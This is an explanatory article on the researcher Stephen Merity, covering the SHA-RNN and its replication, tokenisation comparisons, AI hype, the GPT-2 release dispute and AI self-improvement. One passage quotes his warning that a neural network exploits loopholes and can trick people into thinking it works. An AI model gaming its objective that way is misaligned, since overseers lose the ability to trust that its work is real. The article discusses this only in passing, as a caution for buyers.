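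One part of the design began as a mistake. Merity wanted the head to be able to ignore some of the 1,024 numbers, so he multiplied them by a learned list of weights. He accidentally passed that list through a QRNN, the fast recurrent network he had helped design at Salesforce. The list is the same for every input, so this extra step should have made no difference, yet the model trained worse without it. In the paper, Merity first admitted the accident and then gave a polished explanation, as if he had planned the step. The explanation, which he offered as a guess, was that the extra parameters may let the network change the list during training without losing what it had learned earlier. He also complained that reviewers prefer a confident account with equations to an author who admits not knowing why something works.

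### An attempt to repeat and simplify it

In *SHAQ* (2021), Bharwani, Kushner and colleagues reran Merity's published code and then removed or replaced its parts one at a time. They couldn't reproduce his score of 1.076. The original model reached 1.208 on a Tesla V100 card and 1.146 on an RTX 3090. Each pass took 2.16 hours on the V100, compared with the half hour Merity gave in his notes with the code. Bharwani and colleagues attributed the gap in scores to small differences in training and settings. Merity's instructions do include a second round of training at half the learning rate, while their experiments ran for a fixed 32 passes. He had also warned that bugs remained in the commands.

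Almost every simplification they tried on the V100 improved the score.

| Change | Hours per pass | Parameters (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 54 | 1.208 |
| Boom layer removed | 1.84 | 37 | 1.120 |
| Second matrix in place of the Boom layer's sum | 2.33 | 71 | 1.158 |
| QRNN in place of the LSTM | 0.92 | 45 | 1.126 |
| Learned weights on queries, keys and values removed | 2.12 | 51 | 1.13 |

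On the RTX 3090, a two-layer model scored 1.135, again better than the four-layer model. The position of the attention head mattered more than the number of layers. A four-layer model trained normally with the head in the third or fourth layer, but with the head in the first or second, its score was stuck at 5.07, meaning it had learned almost nothing.

The team concluded that the SHA-RNN was too complicated. That may be right, but none of these versions matched the score Merity reported for the full model. When nearly any change improves a model, the most likely explanation is that the original was badly trained, and parts that look useless in a badly trained model might still help in a well-trained one. The QRNN result is especially hard to interpret because Merity's own team had found in 2018 that QRNNs were clearly worse than LSTMs on the same data.

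Their final design, SHAQ, combined several of the changes. It has 26 million parameters and scored 1.180 after 18.5 hours, against about 69 hours for their run of the original. They base their claim of a fourfold speedup on this comparison. By Merity's timings, however, the original takes only about 12.5 hours, so SHAQ is faster only than their slow rerun. Its real advantage is that it is about half the size of the SHA-RNN.

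### Comparing scores across tokenisations

Merity's paper originally had a second set of results, on WikiText-103 split into word fragments. He removed them because he had normalised the scores incorrectly and built the vocabularies in a way that didn't allow a fair comparison. He replaced them with a discussion of why such comparisons go wrong.

A model that predicts whole words makes fewer and harder predictions than one that predicts characters, so researchers convert one kind of score into the other:

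perplexity per word = 2^(b × N_c / N_w)

Here b is the score in bits per character, N_c is the number of characters in the test text and N_w is the number of words. If words average six characters, counting the space, a score of 1 bit per character means 6 bits per word, or a perplexity of 64.

Merity objected that the conversion overlooks the fact that the model receives the correct token after each prediction, even if it predicted wrongly. Suppose the next word must be either "Dumbledore" or "Gandalf". A word model has to choose between them in one step, while a fragment model only has to predict the first fragment, since the rest of the name is then almost certain. He compared this to guessing a password on a computer that confirms each letter as you go, and called it a "tokenization attack".

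The comparison with passwords is overstated. Someone guessing a password can try again after a wrong letter, but a language model's score gets worse with every token to which it gave a low probability. If a word model gives "Dumbledore" a probability of 1/2, the word adds one bit to the model's total. If a fragment model gives the first fragment 1/2 and the remainder 1, the word also adds one bit. Totals over the same text are therefore comparable if both models can produce every word in it. WikiText's closed vocabulary breaks that condition, because a word model can score well just by predicting the "unknown" marker.

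Merity's argument is stronger as a warning about how to interpret scores. When text is split into word fragments, a rare name may be hard to predict until its first fragment appears, but attention can then find the earlier occurrence and copy the rest. A word model has to predict the whole name at once. One model may therefore beat another because of how its developers split the text, even if its architecture is no better.

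### The case for modest hardware

Merity also used the SHA-RNN to test his belief that work needing a cluster of computers one year could run on a single consumer machine the next. He cited an article on limited computing power that he had put on his website in 2018. He expected this change because people usually find much more efficient ways to get a result once they know it is possible, rather than because of faster chips.

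Merity thought researchers had to choose this goal, and he worried that they weren't doing so. If they study only models that need a cluster, their improvements will mostly help such models. Software reinforces the habit. For example, NVIDIA's fast LSTM code lacked layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a steady range, although LSTMs with it had done well on bytes. Writing his own fast version would have taken about as much work as writing a paper. He compared the choice to the one between mainframes and minicomputers, the smaller machines that led towards personal computers. More practically, he was afraid of building his own work on something a company could take away, such as the free cloud computing credits that friends suggested he use.

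Merity's own results fit this belief fairly well. The 64-layer transformer had scored 1.06 with 235 million parameters, and the SHA-RNN nearly matched that score on a single GPU with less than a quarter of the parameters. The Adaptive Transformer's results fit the belief even better, though they also show that the savings didn't depend on returning to LSTMs.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is a harder case. According to Bharwani and colleagues, it took four days to train on 16 of Google's specialised processors. *24 Hours on an Old Consumer GPU* describes how Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland later tried to match it in 24 hours on a single graphics card. They chose a card from BERT's period, so any saving had to come from methods developed since.

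For the largest models, a lag of one year was never realistic. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) found that the computing used in the biggest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is more than elevenfold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law, which assumes a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* later found slower growth. Even so, a job that fills eight cards needs an eightfold saving in computing to run on one card in the same time, and a job that fills a thousand needs a thousandfold saving. Merity's rule is reasonable for experiments on the scale of enwik8, and it can hold there even as the best models move further out of an individual's reach.

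Large language models mostly stayed with transformers, but some developers returned to combining attention with layers that carry a running summary. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training Zamba* is an interview with Quentin Anthony, who led model training at the startup Zyphra. Zyphra's Zamba2 7B combines attention with state-space layers, which carry information forward much as recurrent networks do but are easier to train in parallel. The SHA-RNN uses a similar idea, but the similarity isn't evidence that it influenced Zyphra.

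### Work since 2019

The SHA-RNN paper appears to be Merity's last research paper, and there is little public record of his work after it. He planned to rebuild its code as a teaching tool and a base for later research. In 2020 he was keeping a journal that he also meant to use as training data for a language model of his own design. In a draft of his November entry, Smerity (2020) wrote that the modelling had "taken a backseat to my writing", but he cut the remark later the same day. He is not known to have released the model.

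In March 2022 he returned to web crawling with Texting Robots, a software library in the programming language Rust. It reads websites' robots.txt files. He thought reliable software for this was surprisingly hard to find. He combined the tests from several existing readers, then ran Texting Robots on all of Common Crawl's robots.txt files, about 34 million tests.

Patent Leaderboard's page for Stephen Joseph Merity lists six patents, all owned by Salesforce and based on his research there. Common Crawl's undated profile describes him as an independent AI researcher, and no source names a later employer. In April 2026, the first entry in Smerity's Hacker News feed was a comment praising Ton Roosendaal, who was stepping down as head of the open-source graphics project Blender.

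## The Smerity blog and Twitter account, and the case against AI hype

Merity has published most of his informal writing in three places. His older site, smerity.com, carries full-length articles, some for other researchers and some for a general audience. He started State of the Smerity after leaving Salesforce and kept his journal there, describing it as "an experiment in writing". He used Twitter (now X) for shorter remarks, and on Hacker News he tells readers who like his comments that he posts similar ones on Twitter. Some of his tweets also appear in his research. In the SHA-RNN paper, he cites one about the scoring error that made him withdraw his WikiText-103 results.

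No source gives readership figures for any of the three. His readers included researchers and at least a few journalists, one of whom once suggested he write a news story. The latest known article on smerity.com dates from 2018 and the latest known journal entry from November 2020, so both sites may be dormant. It is unclear whether he still posts on Twitter.

Merity's *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* (2016) is typical of his technical articles. Before deep learning, programmers had to choose the features a model would look at, such as the prefix "over-" and the root "fit" in "overfitting". Merity argued that deep learning, which was supposed to end this work, had instead shifted much of it to designing a special architecture for each task.

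His main example is the convolutional network, which won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network learns to detect edges by itself, but people decided that it would look at small patches and apply the same detectors everywhere in the picture, and it can't learn to do otherwise. This works well for photographs but less well for the screen of the video game Dota 2, which has a small map in one corner and rows of numbers elsewhere, because a detector that reads numbers is little use on the landscape. Merity wanted programs to choose their own architectures, and a year later he helped build a program at Salesforce that tried to do so. The transformer, which people also designed, has since weakened his complaint because one design now serves a great many tasks.

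### Why striking claims spread

*It's ML, not magic* (2016), where "ML" means machine learning, is Merity's fullest argument about hype. It begins with the dot-com bubble, when a company could raise its valuation by putting "e-" before its name or ".com" after it. Merity called this "prefix investing" and thought "AI-" had become the new prefix. Companies with the label attracted money and press coverage whether or not they had a plan for using the technology.

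He then explains why nobody involved has much reason to object. Founders want to impress investors and journalists, journalists want to impress readers, and investors want to be part of something exciting. One startup had received press coverage for its AI although its product had none and it had no plans to add any. Its representative told Merity that journalists found every other pitch boring, and that mentioning AI was "the only way we got a break".

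Fiction makes this worse, because stories of golems, Frankenstein's creature and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, have given people strong expectations about artificial beings. Commentators with no experience in the field can therefore make confident forecasts, and the media give these forecasts the same weight as the views of experts who disagree. Merity denies that he is appealing to authority. Experts can be wrong, he writes, but they normally have to produce evidence in their field, and he wants the same from everyone else.

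If he is right about these incentives, an exciting claim will spread whether it is true or false, so heavy coverage is weak evidence for it. A hyped claim can still be true. In Merity's own comparison, the dot-com boom, the internet later delivered much of what companies had promised too early.

### Four checks, ten years later

Merity suggests asking about a system's limits, such as how much training data it needs, whether its accuracy falls as the text gets longer, and whether it can handle a name it has never seen. Told that "My friend Rudinyard was mean to me", many systems of the time could not answer "Who was mean to me?" because "Rudinyard" wasn't in their vocabulary. He thought it fair to expect a clear answer about such limits, because anyone who has built a system will have run into them.

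Models that split words into fragments have no trouble with Rudinyard, but the question matters more now that AI agents carry out long jobs. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and never corrects a mistake, would finish a 100-step job without error only about 37% of the time. Some failures are also hard to see. In 2019 Merity warned that a neural network will exploit every loophole it can find and "trick you into thinking it's working". A buyer in 2026 should ask how often an agent fails and how anyone would notice.

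His next check is whether the test data resemble the real world. The newspaper articles in the Penn Treebank date mostly from 1989, the year Merity was born. Programs that did very well on them could do badly on scientific papers and worse on tweets. A high average can also hide failures in the cases that matter. Merity guessed that even a simple self-driving model could score in the high 90s on some reasonable measure of accuracy, but a mistake at high speed can kill someone. He also advised comparing a system with the simplest alternative. On some tests of questions about pictures, a well-tuned program that didn't use the pictures beat more complex ones that did.

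All of this still holds for benchmark scores, but it matters less when the test is the task itself. If a model proves an open conjecture, for example, it has already done real mathematics.

Merity also called any claim of advanced research without a publication "suspect at best". He quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that research done in isolation gets worse, and he dismissed an impressive demonstration that lacked proper evaluation as "anecdata". He did accept that many useful commercial systems would never have a paper.

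This rule would be better restated as distrusting whatever outsiders can't check. By late 2026 AI companies were publishing mathematical proofs by models they had not released, often with code that a proof checker can verify. The checker tests every step, so readers don't have to trust the company or have access to the model, but they still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A valid proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much human help it had. Outsiders may be able to check the whole proof but still be unable to check much of the company's account of how the model found it.

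The last check, for investors, is whether the business would work if free human labour replaced the AI. If it wouldn't, Merity writes, AI won't make it work either. He calls this an "easy upper bound" because he assumes AI will rarely do better than people at real tasks.

Taken literally, the test rejects some good products. A phone keyboard has to suggest the next word between two taps, which no human helper could do at any price. The test also has difficulty with scale. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, points out that governments already pay thousands of people to write propaganda, but that a text generator would let groups without such resources do the same. Unlimited free workers could supply that scale in theory, though somebody would have to recruit and manage them. The test also fails wherever AI does better work than people. It is still useful for finding out whether anyone wants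 the product, because a better model won't help if customers wouldn't use a service staffed by free, instant and highly skilled workers.

### DeepCoder and its headlines

In 2017 Merity followed the press coverage of one research result. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge had built DeepCoder, which writes programs of at most five lines in a small language with 34 functions, such as "sort" and "reverse". It receives five example inputs with their correct outputs and searches for a program that turns each input into its output. A neural network uses the examples to predict which functions the program is likely to contain. A search program then tries combinations of those functions first, which is much faster than trying everything.

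Merity's *Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow* (2017) shows how DeepCoder became a story about theft. One early simplification was that DeepCoder pieced together lines of code from existing software. Later articles called this copying, then "looting" and "stealing", and finally stealing from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. DeepCoder couldn't take code from anywhere. Merity didn't much blame the journalists who first simplified the work, because a full explanation would have lost most readers. The trouble came as others repeated the story without its qualifications. He thought such stories harmed research, partly because disappointment could bring another "AI winter", a period when there is little funding.

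He then wrote his own version of the news story, in which he described a system that could turn a written description into a good program, or even improve itself, as "very far from reality" for now. That was fair in 2017. But one of the false reports he collected claimed that users "only have to describe their program idea and wait", which is roughly what programmers now do with coding agents. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes these agents as systems that write code, run it, inspect the results and try again. All the major AI labs released one in 2025. Merity had promised in 2016 that "the hype will always overtake the research", but in programming the research had caught up with some of the 2017 hype by 2025.

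### The GPT-2 dispute

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller one. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that academic language researchers reacted mostly with hostility, and that many accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. One of these researchers, Matt Gardner, complained in a tweet reprinted by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers Gardner knew of had. Jack Clark, whom Merity had praised in 2016 as a reporter who read research papers for fun, was by then answering critics for OpenAI.

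On 25 February, the podcast TWIML published a live panel discussion of the dispute, with Merity among the guests. The others were Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Anima Anandkumar of NVIDIA and Caltech, and Robert Munro of the translation company Lilt. The listing for Charrington (2019), *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, gives an employer for everyone except Merity, which suggests that he had already left Salesforce. TWIML describes the panel as OpenAI's representatives and "outspoken critics" of its decision, so Merity was presumably a critic, though no source quotes what he said.

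Other people's arguments in the debate are better documented. According to VentureBeat, Askell and Brundage said that OpenAI wasn't confident the model would do more good than harm. Anandkumar replied that secrecy would hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop a determined group from copying the work. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019), added that researchers need open models to check extraordinary claims, which is very close to Merity's rule about publication.

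Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, was more sympathetic. He admitted that outsiders couldn't rule out publicity as a motive, but noted that OpenAI had released hundreds of unselected samples and said how many attempts each featured sample had taken. He still wanted to know how many opening prompts the company had tried. This question is more useful than the charge of hype because OpenAI could have answered it without releasing the model.

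In May OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release". MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had begun with a version 8% of the full size and later published one about a quarter of the full size. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, later that year.

### Language models as echoes

Language models "are not intelligent", Merity wrote that November, "but they do echo intelligence back at us". He limited the claim to models "as they stand". In his account, the people who wrote the training text did the intellectual work, and the model finds and connects pieces of what they wrote. He thought human knowledge was badly organised, with discoveries that nobody followed up and useful facts that nobody could find, and he hoped language models would fix that.

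There was already evidence that models don't simply repeat their training text. Lowe cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-2's samples shared less wording with its training data than human-written text from the test set did. Merity could accept this, because connecting fragments in a new way also produces new sentences. New knowledge is harder for him to explain. When a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, its training data contains no human proof to repeat. Developers also now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so some of what the models learn comes from their own attempts.

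Such proofs still combine techniques people invented, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians, and nobody calls those echoes. Merity's phrase is out of date as a description of the strongest models in 2026, though it remains a good explanation of where they got most of their knowledge.

### Self-improving systems and AI risk

A brief remark in *It's ML, not magic* bears on the debate about AI risk. Merity writes that arguments from the exponential growth of hardware, or from self-improving systems, tend "to remove any evidence requirements from a conversation". He is asking for evidence, and doesn't argue that such systems are impossible or that there is no risk.

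People who worry about self-improvement can now supply some of that evidence. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, called the automation of research and development the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of advances in which AI helps build better AI. For this to begin, AI only has to take over more of the researchers' work, not rewrite itself, and by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading labs. In *Import AI 482*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes another example, AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write faster kernels for Huawei's AI chips. Kernels are the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations, and faster ones let developers train larger models on the same chips. Clark links the project to recursive self-improvement.

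These examples show that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but not how far the process will go. If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Much therefore depends on whether AI can also speed up experiments and the choice of what to study. Researchers can measure that, so the argument no longer has to rest on the idea of a self-improving machine alone.

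Waiting for evidence also has a drawback. Lowe, writing about misuse, asks whether researchers should put off deciding how to handle dangerous work until someone has done harm with it. VentureBeat cites Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who regards thinking about such risks as safety engineering rather than fearmongering. Merity's standard is good for deciding what to believe but less suitable for deciding on precautions, which people often have to take before they know whether they need them.

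Merity has made no known public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction. The SHA-RNN paper has a few jokes about superhuman AI, including an offer to accept help from "a kind AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but they don't show what he thinks of the risk.

In *It's ML, not magic: machine learning can be prejudiced*, Merity compared prejudice in machine learning to a security flaw, which people tend to notice only after it has done damage. Google's speech recognition worked better for men than for women, even though Google had some of the best machine learning teams in the world. He feared what less capable companies would do with decisions about loans, jobs and crime.

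A model can still be biased after race or sex is removed from the data, because it can often infer them from other details, such as a postcode. A program that learns from past hiring decisions will also learn the recruiters' biases. Overall accuracy can hide these biases. As Merity puts it, scoring 99% on a test is little evidence that you can multiply if 99% of the questions were addition. He suggested a set of basic precautions like those for web security, but doubted that they would be enough.

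### Conduct at conferences

After the 2017 meeting of NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, Merity wrote about how researchers treated each other. He praised its sessions on fairness and the work of groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but thought the community was still driving people away. He asked speakers to drop risky jokes, because they add little to a talk and can make someone feel unwelcome. He wanted every conference to have a code of conduct, with the staff and procedures to enforce it in place before anything went wrong. He also criticised the lack of childcare and the visa refusals that had kept some researchers away.

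The conference's name had become a source of sexual jokes. *NIPS Name Debate* (2018) mentions inappropriate jokes at the 2017 meeting, and the organisers changed the name to NeurIPS in 2018, according to the introduction to Pinker's *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*. In a later statement on its code of conduct, NeurIPS reserved the right to bar violators from future events. Merity had asked for this sort of enforcement, but no source links either change to his article.
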